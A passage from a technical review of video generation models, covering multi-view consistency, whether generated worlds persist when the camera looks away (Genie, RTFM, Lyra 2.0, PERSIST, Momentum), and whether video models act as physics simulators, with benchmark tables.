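Among the systems compared, those with more synchronized data did not do better. On 200 stock clips, SyncVid matched 1,332 pixels in moving regions. Reshoot-Anything, which Zanjani and colleagues describe as depending less on paired footage, matched 1,268. ReCamMaster, which was trained on the collection of simulated pairs that SyncVid also uses, matched 1,073. In static regions, Reshoot-Anything matched 1,989 pixels and SyncVid 1,834. Viewers still preferred SyncVid's videos to Reshoot-Anything's in 47% of comparisons and Reshoot-Anything's in 22%, with the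 rest tied.

### Two or three cameras in training, five in use

*MVISTA-4D* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts how a robot's workspace will change. It generates color and depth video for several cameras from an instruction and one color image with measured depth. The model builds on the generator Wan 2.2, and its new training data include more than 18,000 simulated robot episodes.

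For each point in one view, the model searches for matching information along the epipolar line in every other view, then adjusts the search positions slightly. Removing this exchange between views raised one measure of error in the reconstructed 3D points from 6.5 to 8.3. Attention along the epipolar lines without the adjustment gave 7.3, so the adjustment accounted for a little under half of the improvement.

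The model was trained on two or three views at a time, yet it can often generate four or five. This generalization is useful but narrow, because the model learned from multi-view examples how two views relate and then applied that relation to more views. Each simulated episode had 16 cameras, so the model saw many viewpoints during training, but never more than three together. Going from one view to two would be a much larger step. Wang and colleagues also found that generating some views first and then the rest gave more stable results than adding all the views at once, so they used that procedure for their main tests.

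### Large collections of real multi-camera footage

*Full-4D* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used the largest new collection of real footage. The collection contains more than 10,000 hours of people acting and interacting, with six synchronized cameras around each scene. Chen and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 model on about 60,000 clips from it. The model combines a point cloud from a depth network, like the one in Yu and colleagues' system, with attention between patches that share a camera or an instant.

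Training on multi-camera footage alone was not enough to keep the views consistent. One version of the model trained on the same six-camera clips but generated each view separately, and its people and rooms changed from view to view. Software matched 101,000 points between this version's output and the input video, compared with 541,000 for the complete model. A version missing only the attention between cameras at the same instant had 390,000 matched points, and people moved differently in different views.

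The count of matched points can mislead, however. Without the point cloud, the model often copied the input viewpoint instead of moving the camera. It still reached 469,000 matches because an unchanged view is easy to match. ReCamMaster scored slightly higher than Full-4D (0.736 to 0.719) on another consistency measure, which projects points between views, although ReCamMaster's clips sometimes contained several copies of one person. DimensionX, another system in the comparison, generated people who faced the camera from every viewpoint.

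Van Hoorick and colleagues' AnyView, by contrast, uses no depth network. For each pixel in both the input camera's view and the requested one, the model receives the direction of the viewing ray and a second quantity that fixes where the ray lies in space. It has to learn from examples what the new camera would see. The team started from Nvidia's 2-billion-parameter generator Cosmos-Predict2 and trained it on 12 datasets. These include more than 100,000 episodes of synchronized footage, mostly of robots.

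They also ran the model several times on the same input to see where its outputs varied. In one scene, the objects' positions varied mainly along the input camera's line of sight. A single camera leaves depth ambiguous, and this ambiguity appears in the output of a strong generator. If the model generates the left view in one run and the right view in another, it may place the person 3 m away in the first and 4 m away in the second. Each view would be consistent with the input video but not with the other view. Better training on pairs of views would not remove this problem, because the input allows both distances. The model has to use the same distance for all the cameras.

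### Adding the paths of 3D points

*Learning the 4D World Through Point Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) introduces the Video-Point Model (VPM), which adds geometric labels to multi-view video. Built on Nvidia's Cosmos 3, VPM receives the recent past from several cameras and predicts the future in all of them. It also predicts where individual points on robots, objects and people will move in 3D. The training loss is

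loss = denoising error + a × tracking error + b × matching error

where a and b set the weights of the two added terms. The tracking error compares the predicted paths with the true ones. The matching error is low when the network's attention connects the same physical point in different views. A point on the cup's rim has one path through space, so every camera's video has to fit that path.

The labels come from 10,000 simulated clips of tabletop manipulation and city streets. To separate the effects, the researchers fine-tuned Cosmos 3 on the same data to generate each view separately, and trained VPM both with and without the point paths. The table shows results on 100 real sequences of people in a furnished, home-like space and on CMU Panoptic, a multi-camera dataset of people that was not in the training data. A lower MEt3R error is better. The point score is the percentage of tracked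 points that land close enough to their true 3D positions.

| Model | Home-like space: MEt3R error | Home-like space: point score | CMU Panoptic: MEt3R error | CMU Panoptic: point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3, each view separately | 0.015 | 20.5 | 0.060 | 30.1 |
| VPM, video only | 0.010 | 26.5 | 0.037 | 34.7 |
| VPM, video and point paths | 0.007 | 33.9 | 0.029 | 42.0 |

Generating the views together improved the point score, and adding the point paths improved it by slightly more on both tests. Both versions of VPM had the same training budget, so longer training does not explain the gain from the point paths. Joint training on multi-view video therefore left errors in 3D motion that explicit labels could reduce. Even the best version put most points too far from their true positions.

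VPM has an easier task than a model that starts from one phone video, because its input shows the past from several sides, leaving less to invent. It needs the camera positions, and its point labels cover only the robot and selected objects, not loose clothing or hair. The results show what multi-view training and labels can add, but they are little evidence of what single-view training achieves alone.

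### What the single-view base contributes

The systems were trained on very different amounts of multi-view data, and most also use geometric guidance during generation. They were also scored on different tests, so a high score cannot be attributed to the amount of multi-view data alone.

| System | Synchronized footage of moving scenes | Other added training | Geometric help during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
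| TrajectoryCrafter, Yu and colleagues | none | 60,000 pairs from single-camera video, 120,000 static samples | depth network |
| *ChronosObserver* | none | none | depth networks and a shared store of points |
| *4Real-Video-V2* | simulated only | static scenes, warped single-camera video | none |
| MVISTA-4D, Wang and colleagues | over 18,000 simulated robot episodes, some real ones | none | measured depth of the first frame |
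| SyncVid, Zanjani and colleagues | 36,000 simulated pairs | about 13,500 static pairs | 3D reconstruction |
| Full-4D, Chen and colleagues | about 60,000 real six-camera clips | none | depth network |
| AnyView, Van Hoorick and colleagues | over 100,000 real and simulated episodes | static scenes | none |

Zanjani and colleagues kept the added data fixed and changed the base model, using two sizes of Wan 2.1. The 1.3-billion-parameter version matched 217 pixels between views, and the 14-billion-parameter version matched 308. The larger model's better training video may again explain part of the difference. Either way, the model that was better at generating ordinary video also made better synchronized views after training on the same paired footage.

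Full-4D lost most of its advantage from training on real multi-camera footage when it was tested on scenes unlike that footage. On scenes from its own six-camera collection that it had not trained on, Full-4D scored 15.5 decibels, while TrajectoryCrafter, which trained without any synchronized footage, scored 13.6. That means Full-4D had about 35% less squared error. On four of the iPhone scenes, the scores were 14.6 and 14.3, or about 6% less error for Full-4D, though TrajectoryCrafter's result there is partly due to its depth network.

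AnyView allows the cleanest comparison because it has no depth network and Van Hoorick and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random weights. They trained another version from the pretrained weights on only the two simulated datasets that GCD used. The table gives PSNR in decibels for the iPhone scenes, where the viewpoint changes little, and the average PSNR over five test sets of unfamiliar scenes or datasets, where the viewpoint changes a lot.

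| Starting point and multi-view data | iPhone scenes, small change of view | Unfamiliar test sets, large change of view |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all 12 datasets | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Pretrained weights, two simulated datasets | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Pretrained weights, all 12 datasets | 13.5 | 11.6 |

For small changes of view, a pretrained model given a little simulated data scored 2 decibels higher in PSNR than a model trained on the full collection without pretraining. We would expect this if pretraining had already given the model knowledge that a little simulated data could unlock. For large changes, the model trained on the full collection without pretraining did better than the pretrained model given a little data, and adding pretraining to the full collection gained only 0.2 decibels. The choice of measure may partly explain this, because when the input hides most of the new view, a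 plausible guess gets almost as low a PSNR as a bad one. Structural similarity showed a clearer benefit, at 0.33 with pretraining and 0.28 without.

The benefit of pretraining also depended on how much multi-view footage of a given kind was available. On driving scenes from the Lyft dataset, which had only 296 training episodes, pretraining raised the score by 3.3 decibels. On the two largest robot datasets, with about 30,000 and 54,000 episodes, the network that started from random weights scored 2.1 and 2.5 decibels higher than the pretrained one. Van Hoorick and colleagues write that training from scratch consistently made results worse, but their figures for these two datasets contradict that. With thousands of similar scenes, a network can apparently learn the task directly from multi-view footage, so pretraining on single-camera video matters less.

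Together, these comparisons suggest that video models have a prior for multi-view consistency that can be unlocked, rather than consistency emerging on its own, at least for moderate changes of viewpoint. They don't show how much of this prior came from single-camera video, because the base models may also have trained on some multi-view footage. We could credit the prior to single-camera video alone only if a base model trained without multi-view footage passed the same tests.

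## Does the generated world persist while the camera looks away?

The static parts of a generated world often persist when the camera leaves and comes back, largely because developers give their models access to earlier frames. In most current systems, though, a moving person or vehicle stops when it goes out of view and is in the same place when the camera returns. The systems that keep unseen things moving rely on a built-in store of the scene and on training data that ordinary video doesn't provide.

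### Why interactive models forget

Interactive models forget because they can use only a limited number of past frames. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit at a few seconds of footage, even after compression. Longer histories require much more computation. According to *RTFM* (2025), World Labs' announcement of a real-time world model, an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames per second amounts to more than 100,000 tokens (the patches a transformer processes) every second. An hour of history would hold about 360 million tokens, and the model would have to process all of them for each new frame.

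Oasis, an AI imitation of Minecraft from late 2024, generated each frame from the previous one, which was too little history to preserve the world off camera. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, noted that a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground found a new world afterwards. A frame full of blue sky contains no information about the surrounding hills, so the model has to generate new ones.

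*Lyra 2.0* (Shen, Bahmani and colleagues, 2026) names the two weaknesses of generating video in sequence. Spatial forgetting is the loss of places that drop out of the model's limited history. Temporal drifting is the buildup of small errors, which shifts colors and warps shapes even if the camera never turns back. Exploration makes drifting worse because newly revealed areas overlap little with the early, accurate frames.

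The two problems need different remedies. To counter drifting, Shen and colleagues deliberately corrupt the history in 70% of training steps. They blend the past latents with noise, with the clean latents making up at least half of the mix, and the model denoises the result in a single step. The model must then produce the correct next frames from this slightly wrong history. When they trained without this corruption, a score that compares the style of the first and last frames fell from 85.1 to 78.0, and accuracy in following the requested camera path fell from 63.9 to 53.9. The score for the look of individual frames rose from 43.4 to 47.9, so a test of single frames would have favored the version that drifted.

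### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known example of persistence without a stored 3D scene. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2 could redraw places that had gone out of view and keep a world consistent for up to a minute. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, the model often started to hallucinate much earlier.

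In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3, a successor that generates 720p video at 24 frames per second as the user moves around. They wrote that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with visual memory reaching back as far as a minute, and called this consistency "an emergent capability". One demonstration shows a ruined Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, and the trees beside it stay the same although they go in and out of view.

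"Emergent" here means that Genie 3 doesn't depend on an explicit 3D representation, though its access to the past is still engineered. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that when a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to information from a minute ago, and must do this several times per second. The network may have learned, without being told, how to use those old frames to draw the place again from a new angle. The only evidence for this is demonstrations, since the announcement gives no revisit scores and doesn't describe the training data.

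*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the next version of Genie on October 27, 2026, with "steering powered by Gemini models". Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, states that Gemini Omni anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behavior, while other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep it coherent. According to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complex prompt into steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes.

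This arrangement makes it harder to credit the video model with the world's coherence. If a stove catches fire in a generated kitchen and the sprinklers come on later, a language model may have kept track of the fire in words. Google DeepMind acknowledges that even with this help, "Visual details and object permanence can shift or drift over time". The problem is more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex edits, and when the user moves around the scene.

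Published figures for how long these worlds last seem to conflict. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, but DeepMind had said that Genie 3 supported a few minutes of interaction. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that the comparison is with the trial version of Genie 3. The "few minutes" described the research preview of August 2025. DeepMind's page for Genie 4 lists only "around a minute" of continuous interaction, so two minutes is probably an upper limit rather than a typical session. The one-minute figure for Genie 3's visual memory measures how far back the model can recall a place, not how long the world lasts.

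### Keeping past frames in context

The most direct remedy for forgetting is to fit more history into a fixed number of tokens. FramePack, which Shen and colleagues build on, does this by cutting recent frames into small patches and older frames into large ones, so it loses detail from the distant past. The first image always stays at full resolution as an anchor.

This mainly reduces drifting. When Shen and colleagues removed FramePack from their system, the style score fell from 85.1 to 80.6, and the reprojection error, which measures how much depth disagrees between frames, rose from 0.069 to 0.079. But a compressed history still favors recent frames, and the frames needed when the camera returns may be hundreds of frames old.

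### Storing frames with their camera poses

World Labs' RTFM selects past frames by where the camera was instead of by how recent they are. It saves each frame with the camera's position and orientation. When the user moves, it retrieves saved frames from nearby poses and generates the next frame from them and the new pose. World Labs calls this "context juggling". If a user sees a cup on a table, wanders for an hour and comes back, the model receives the earlier frames of the table. The compute needed for each new frame doesn't grow with the length of the visit.

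RTFM assumes only that every frame has a pose in three-dimensional space, and the network never has to output the geometry of objects. World Labs says the world "will never be forgotten", but its announcement includes no measurements of persistence and leaves moving worlds for later development.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), published in September, announced a larger model on the same principle. It can take in more than a hundred images, each placed at a position in space, and generate up to a minute of 1440p video along a path the user designs. World Labs' technical report on *Atlas* (2026), dated December 8, describes a model with 14 billion parameters and a context of 128 views. Each image may carry a camera pose, a timestamp or both. The timestamp matters for moving scenes because it records when a stored view was accurate. World Labs reports that Atlas beat earlier methods in nearly every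 setting on tests of novel view synthesis. These tests resemble a revisit because the model must generate a place from a new angle using other views of it.

### Storing the scene in 3D

A third approach stores the geometry itself. GEN3C redraws its own earlier frames as 3D points from the next camera pose, and the generator fills in the holes. TrajectoryCrafter does the same with a recorded video. The long-term spatial memory system gathers its history into one growing point cloud. *Learning 3D Persistent Embodied World Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that generates depth along with color, and software that collects both into a 3D map to guide later video.

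Stored geometry can also make errors worse. If the generator draws a table leg slightly bent, the depth network adds a bent leg to the store, and the store then tells the generator to draw it bent. Shen and colleagues try to avoid this loop by using geometry only to find and align old frames. Their system, Lyra 2.0, works in four steps:

1. It estimates a depth map for each generated frame and saves it separately, without merging the maps into one scene.
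2. For the next camera position, it projects every saved frame's points into the new view and picks the five frames that together cover most of it.
3. It calculates where each point of those five frames should appear in the new view, and passes on these positions without the colors.
4. The generator draws the new frames from the five old ones, using the positions as a guide.

Leaving out the colors matters because a picture drawn from 3D points has holes and stretched edges, which a generator tends to copy.

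Shen and colleagues compared these approaches on Tanks and Temples, a set of real scenes that their training data did not include. Each system started from one image and generated a video of 800 frames or more. Long-term spatial memory and Context as Memory, which retrieves old frames whose field of view overlaps the new one, had no public code, so the researchers rebuilt both.

| System | What it consults | Look of frames | Style, first to last frame | Following the camera path | Reprojection error (lower is better) |
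|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yume1.5 | compressed history | 28.7 | 78.6 | – | 0.083 |
| Context as Memory | old frames chosen by pose | 34.2 | 82.8 | 31.9 | 0.056 |
| Long-term spatial memory | one growing point cloud | 34.4 | 79.7 | 45.1 | 0.059 |
| GEN3C | views drawn from stored depth | 21.8 | 75.5 | 70.9 | 0.054 |
| Lyra 2.0 | old frames aligned through depth | 43.4 | 85.1 | 63.9 | 0.069 |

Every system with a spatial memory had a lower reprojection error than Yume1.5, which relies only on compressed history. GEN3C followed the camera path best and had the lowest error, but its frames looked worst, and their lack of detail may explain part of its lead on geometry. Lyra 2.0 had the best frames and the least drift, but three simpler systems had more consistent geometry. When Shen and colleagues replaced Lyra 2.0's separate depth maps with a single merged point cloud, camera accuracy fell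 from 63.9 to 49.9, but the reprojection error, which reflects how well the frames agree, hardly changed (0.067). None of these measures separately scores the frames where the camera returns to an earlier place, and all of the scenes are static.

Garcin and colleagues go further with PERSIST, whose memory is a 3D scene that the model itself updates. At each step, one network predicts the next state of a block of space around the user, encoded from a grid of small cubes called voxels. A second network predicts where the camera will be. The software projects the block onto the camera's image, preserving the order of near and far surfaces, and a third network generates the frame from that projection. Because the block has a fixed size, the computing resources it needs stay constant, but the memory loses any place that falls outside it.

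Garcin and colleagues found in both measurements and a user study that PERSIST had substantially better spatial memory, 3D consistency and long-run stability than models that use recent or retrieved frames. PERSIST can start from one ordinary image, but its training required the true voxels and camera poses, which the researchers took from a simulated environment. The results therefore show what a model can do when trained on the 3D state, which single-view footage never provides.

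### Things that should change while unseen

Even a perfect memory of past frames misplaces anything that has moved since. If the phone points away for four seconds while a person walks by at 1.5 m per second, a stored frame still shows the table in the right place but the person 6 m from their current position.

Garcin and colleagues' definition of an interactive environment makes the difference precise. A simulator works in two steps:

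next state ~ p(next state | state, action)

frame = Ω(state)

The rule p advances the entire scene, and Ω shows the part that the camera can see. The walker's position changes in the first step, whichever way the phone points. A model that works from past frames has only one step:

next frame ~ q(next frame | recent or retrieved frames, action)

Here nothing updates the walker unless the network works out, from old pictures, how far a person would have gone by now.

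In current models, the world mostly does not persist while the camera looks away. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) presents WRBench, a test on 9,600 videos from 23 models that users steer in four different ways. It first checks that the camera moved as requested, then that the scene stayed continuous and recognizable while in view, and only then whether a returning object fits the event that was under way. This order prevents a model from passing because its camera never looked away. The consistent finding was that a returning object resumes in the state it was in when the camera turned away.

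*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) describes STEVO-Bench, which hides a changing object by turning the camera away, placing an obstacle in front of it, or turning off the light. The last two methods are useful because a model may fail a look-away test by handling camera movement badly. The benchmark separately evaluates whether the process continues, whether it continues in a physically plausible way, and whether the scene stays coherent. Its results also showed limits in models' ability to keep a process going while it is hidden.

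*World Observer* (2026) objects that WRBench, STEVO-Bench and a third test, MemoBench, use a vision-language model as the judge, which can rate whether an object's return looks natural but cannot verify where the object went. This objection barely weakens the main finding, because a judge can easily see that a rolling ball did not move while the camera was away. It matters more for better video models, since a car that reappears 20 m down the road looks as natural as one that reappears 30 m down the road.

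Several groups now explicitly simulate what happens out of view. *LiveWorld* (2026) splits the scene into a static 3D background and a set of active things, and uses virtual monitors to advance those things through time while the user looks elsewhere. The system must decide in advance what counts as active. *World Observer* instead generates a panoramic video alongside the user's view. The panorama covers every direction, so objects stay in it when the user turns around, although walls can still hide them.

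### Momentum: a world state made of videos

*Momentum* (Savov, Ailuro et al., 2026) uses many virtual cameras as its memory. It places up to four groups of eight cameras around a street intersection. The cameras in each group share one position and face outward at 45-degree intervals. They keep filming the generated street even when the user looks away.

Momentum starts from one image per reference camera. One model generates about the next three seconds of video for all eight cameras in a group together. Momentum uses depth to lift these videos into 3D and redraws them from the position of a neighboring group. The model then generates that group's videos to match, so the same car can drive out of one group's view and into the next. A second model generates the user's view, using the nearest group's video from the same instant. Several users could therefore walk through one set of reference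 videos and see the same events.

The training and test data come from CARLA, a driving simulator, because Savov and colleagues found no large public collection that pairs synchronized reference video with a moving camera. Each session lasts 30 seconds and has up to 10 vehicles and 25 pedestrians, and the user's camera returns to places it has already seen. They tested on 30 sessions at new intersections in familiar towns and 30 in a town left out of training.

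To score moving objects, they compare the area that vehicles, people and animals cover in the generated video with the area in the simulator's recording:

overlap = area covered in both videos / area covered in either video

Momentum's overlap score was 0.198 in familiar towns and 0.190 in the new one. These scores are 130.2% and 126.2% higher than the 0.086 and 0.084 of a version that used only the starting images, in which the street stays frozen. An overlap of 0.19 is still low. Part of the shortfall comes from the measure, which compares the output only with the future that the simulator recorded. A generated car that turns left where the recorded car went straight adds nothing to the score, even if it stays consistent from every camera. Another part comes from drawing the user's view, since the second model reached only 0.265 and 0.230 when it used the simulator's true videos. The score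 also averages over all frames that contain moving objects, not only those in which something comes back into view.

Savov and colleagues warn that a frozen scene can score well on overlap. When a 4 m car moves 1 m forward, a frozen copy overlaps the real car by 3 m, out of the 5 m that either one covers, and scores 0.6. If a model instead moves the car 1 m backward, the overlap is 2 m out of 6 m and the score falls to 0.33, even though the model at least shows that the car moved.

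The researchers observed this bias in a separate test of the reference videos. They compared their model with a baseline that repeats its starting frame. They also measured how much objects moved from one half second to the next, and how far this differed from the recording. The results for the unseen town are:

| Measure | Frozen starting frame | Model that generates one camera at a time | Model that generates eight cameras together |
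|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the recorded image, in decibels | 31.9 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| Overlap of moving objects | 0.228 | 0.186 | 0.097 |
| Difference in amount of movement (lower is better) | 0.593 | 0.519 | 0.234 |

The frozen frame scored best on both standard measures, and the one-camera model, which hardly moved anything, came second. Only the last row shows that the eight-camera model made the street about as busy as the real one. Matching the amount of movement is a weak requirement, because cars could move by the right amount in the wrong directions. Savov and colleagues therefore recommend reading the overlap score and the movement gap together. Their main comparison doesn't report the movement gap. Still, Momentum's lead in that comparison is over a memory of the street built from still images, which a bias toward still scenes would favor.

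### What engineered memory says about single-view training

When a system with an external memory correctly shows a place again, the memory may be responsible, or the generator may have learned to keep the scene consistent. GEN3C's memory supplies nearly the whole picture, so a correct revisit is little evidence of what the generator learned. RTFM gives its network earlier images and a new camera pose, and the network has to infer the view from that pose. Genie 3 has only its own past output to draw on, which makes it the best candidate for learned persistence, but it is also one of the least documented systems.

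These systems don't show whether training on single-view video alone can make a generated world persist. RTFM and Atlas use camera poses. Shen and colleagues trained Lyra 2.0 on about 10,000 clips of static scenes, each filmed by one camera, but other networks supplied the poses and depths. In *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), World Labs itself classes both Genie 3 and RTFM as renderers, which produce convincing pixels without an explicit understanding of 3D structure. Such a network could still have an implicit understanding, as probes of large generators suggest for static scenes.

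For change that happens off camera, the evidence points more clearly to the training data. PERSIST learned from a simulator's voxels and Momentum from synchronized cameras, while most of the models in WRBench froze whatever was out of view. Ordinary video can also show the results of unseen change, as when a camera pans away from someone and back. Brodjian and colleagues' small transformer learned to keep track of discs that vanished for several frames, although its training data showed each moment from only one viewpoint. But a training clip of a few seconds rarely includes a look away, a wait and a return, and a model can predict most clips well without tracking anything off camera. Training a plain generator on long single-camera videos full of such returns, without poses or simulator data, would show whether its failure comes from the footage or from the way it stores the past.

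## Are video models general simulators of the world?

Video models are already general renderers that can produce convincing footage of almost any kind of scene. Their predictions of what would happen next are uneven, improving quickly but still weak on forces and collisions. There is evidence that their internal states follow the state of the world, but only for a few quantities in simple scenes. Much of the argument over whether they are "world simulators" mixes up these three abilities.

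### Three meanings of "simulator"

Suppose a person walking past the table knocks the cup with an elbow. A renderer of plausible footage only has to produce a video that looks real, whether the cup falls or just wobbles. A predictor of consequences has to show what this particular knock would do, and how the result would change if the elbow moved faster. A state tracker has internal values that correspond to the cup's position, speed and weight, and it updates them as the real ones would change, even while the cup is off camera.

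Realistic rendering, prediction and state tracking are separate abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee having another. A model that has seen enough cups fall may predict the next fall by imitation, without representing the cup's weight internally. An accurate physics engine that draws crude cartoons tracks the state correctly, but its output looks nothing like real footage. Each ability also needs its own evidence. Viewers' judgments and image-quality scores are evidence about rendering, and comparisons with what really happened are evidence about prediction. Only experiments that read or change a model's internal features give direct evidence about state tracking.

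In his 2024 essay *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière examined what OpenAI's claim about Sora would require. A physics engine computes the state of a scene step by step and then draws it, and some cognitive scientists believe that people predict how objects fall using a rough mental version of one. Sora doesn't work this way, because it denoises all the frames of a clip together. Millière took more seriously the weaker claim that the model's features represent some physical properties of the scene and that these representations shape the video. Probing and editing experiments on video generators test this claim, with mixed results so far.

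### Does good prediction require modeling causes?

The main theoretical argument that video models are general simulators extends the argument about geometry to causes. A network that represents gravity and the speed of a falling cup should predict the next frames with less error than one that doesn't, so training on enough video should favor networks that represent them. The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that people learn about the world mainly through vision, and calls video generation a direct and comprehensive route to a world model.

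But learning correlations may lower the error almost as well. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), says that current generators have learned regularities such as falling objects and flowing liquids, but the laws behind them do not constrain the output. Captions make the question harder to settle. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a prompt mentions a falling apple, the apple may fall because the model represents the dynamics or only because the prompt described it.

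*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests the argument directly by training diffusion transformers from scratch on videos made with a physics simulator. The videos show colored shapes moving in two dimensions, without textures or captions. In one set a ball moves sideways at constant speed, in another two balls collide without losing energy, and in a third a ball falls along a parabola. The model receives the first three frames, which is enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest of a 32-frame clip. Software then finds each ball in the generated frames and compares its speed with the correct one.

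Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the models became almost perfect. For constant motion, the smallest model, trained on 30,000 videos, had a velocity error of 0.022. A model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos reached 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured even on the true videos. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times higher. Neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced this error. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, a medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

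Extra data unsurprisingly didn't help, because more videos from the same range of speeds contain no information about faster balls. More telling, the networks didn't learn the simplest rule that fits the data, which is that the speed stays the same. The hope that single-camera video will teach multi-view consistency relies on networks tending to learn simple explanations, because one 3D world is the simplest explanation of many clips. Here the networks didn't learn a rule far simpler than that.

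Further tests suggest that the models copied the nearest training cases instead. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, then tested it on speeds in between. The generated balls sped up or slowed down toward one of the trained ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model got most of the in-between speeds right. In another test, the model trained only on fast balls, in videos mirrored so that balls moved in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn around.

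The researchers also tested which features determine the nearest case. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square immediately after the given frames, and it turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. Pairwise comparisons of the attributes showed that color mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape. Kang and colleagues suggest that this order could explain why video generators struggle to keep an object's shape.

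The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulated world, a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object (such as balls, bars and a jar) fall and collide. That gives 70 combinations, of which the researchers kept ten for testing. People then judged which generated videos looked physically impossible:

| Model | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
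|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| Largest | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| Largest | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| Smaller | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The number of training videos rose from 600,000 to 6 million as the number of combinations increased, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of volume. But the results on familiar combinations hardly changed, which suggests that variety mattered more. Increasing model size also helped, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim about scale.

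Generating one walk from two sides at once is more like this test than the test with faster balls, because ordinary video shows walkers from every side, but not at the same moment. In a related experiment, a model trained on videos of a moving square beside a still ball and a moving ball beside a still square could generate videos of both moving together. Those two movements were independent, however, whereas two views of one walker have to match.

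Defenders of the general claim can reply that these models were tiny and that internet video covers a far wider range of speeds and shapes, so most real requests fall within that range. Kang and colleagues also recommend more varied training data, but they warn that speeds, joint positions, camera angles and goals vary continuously and combine in too many ways for any collection to cover easily. They also found that video sometimes lacks the information needed to predict what happens next. When a ball is almost exactly as wide as a gap, a difference of about a pixel decides whether it passes through, and the model produced plausible but wrong outcomes.

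### One model for many kinds of scene

A conventional simulator usually covers one kind of process, such as fluids or rigid objects, while a single video model covers kitchens, oceans and dogs. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's study of Veo 3, provides the best-known evidence of this breadth. The researchers tested the model zero-shot, meaning without training it for the tasks, by giving it a starting image and a written instruction. They analyzed 18,384 generated videos, judging a dozen attempts by eye for each of 62 tasks and measuring performance more systematically for seven others.

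The tasks ranged from finding edges in a photograph to showing whether an object floats, drawing an object from a new angle and planning a route. In the maze test, a red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. This improvement is the study's best support for the view that abilities grow with each generation of models, although Google has not disclosed how the two models differ in size or data.

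Veo 3 failed at some basic geometry. When the researchers showed it an object before and after a change and asked it to apply the same change to another object, it usually succeeded with color and size changes. On reflections and rotations it did worse than guessing, which would succeed a third of the time.

It is also hard to tell which model solved a task, because a language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot navigation tasks from the image alone, so the video model contributed to those. They left measuring physical prediction to other benchmarks.

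Tests of the newer models have been less favorable. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* covered 12 kinds of reasoning and found that video models keep space and motion coherent over short periods but are limited in following long chains of cause and effect and strict geometric constraints. It concludes that they are promising when used alongside a dedicated reasoning model but unreliable alone.

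*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models on 27 tasks, such as untying a knot. The score multiplies progress toward the goal by how well the video follows the rules, so motionless videos and videos that reach the goal by breaking the rules score low. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 44.4, Kling 3.0 with 44.0, Sora 2 with 36.7 and Veo 3.1 with 32.0.

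These scores don't measure how far the models are from general ability, because the team kept only tasks that at least one leading model had solved and at least one had failed. The kinds of failure are more informative. Objects changed identity, collapsed or broke the rules partway through. He and colleagues also examined the denoising process and found that later steps mostly refine the model's early guess, so a wrong guess tends to persist in the finished video.

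### How 2026 models score on physics

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) examines whether video models discover the laws of physics or only predict pixels well. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, uses film of 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each carried out twice and filmed by three cameras. An image-to-video model receives the frame at the three-second mark and a description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

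Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark. They corrected misleading prompts, removed movement that had nothing to do with the experiment, and introduced a new score for each clip:

score = ¼ × [min(1, E_repeat / E_model) + the sum over three overlap measures of min(1, O_model / O_repeat)]

E is the average squared pixel error compared with the filmed result. The three O values measure whether movement happens in the right place, at the right time and with the right strength. "Repeat" marks the values for the second real take of the experiment, so a full score means the generated clip matches the film as well as that take does. The corrections affected 57.6% of the clips and considerably changed the ranking of six models, so scores on the original benchmark are not comparable with the new ones.

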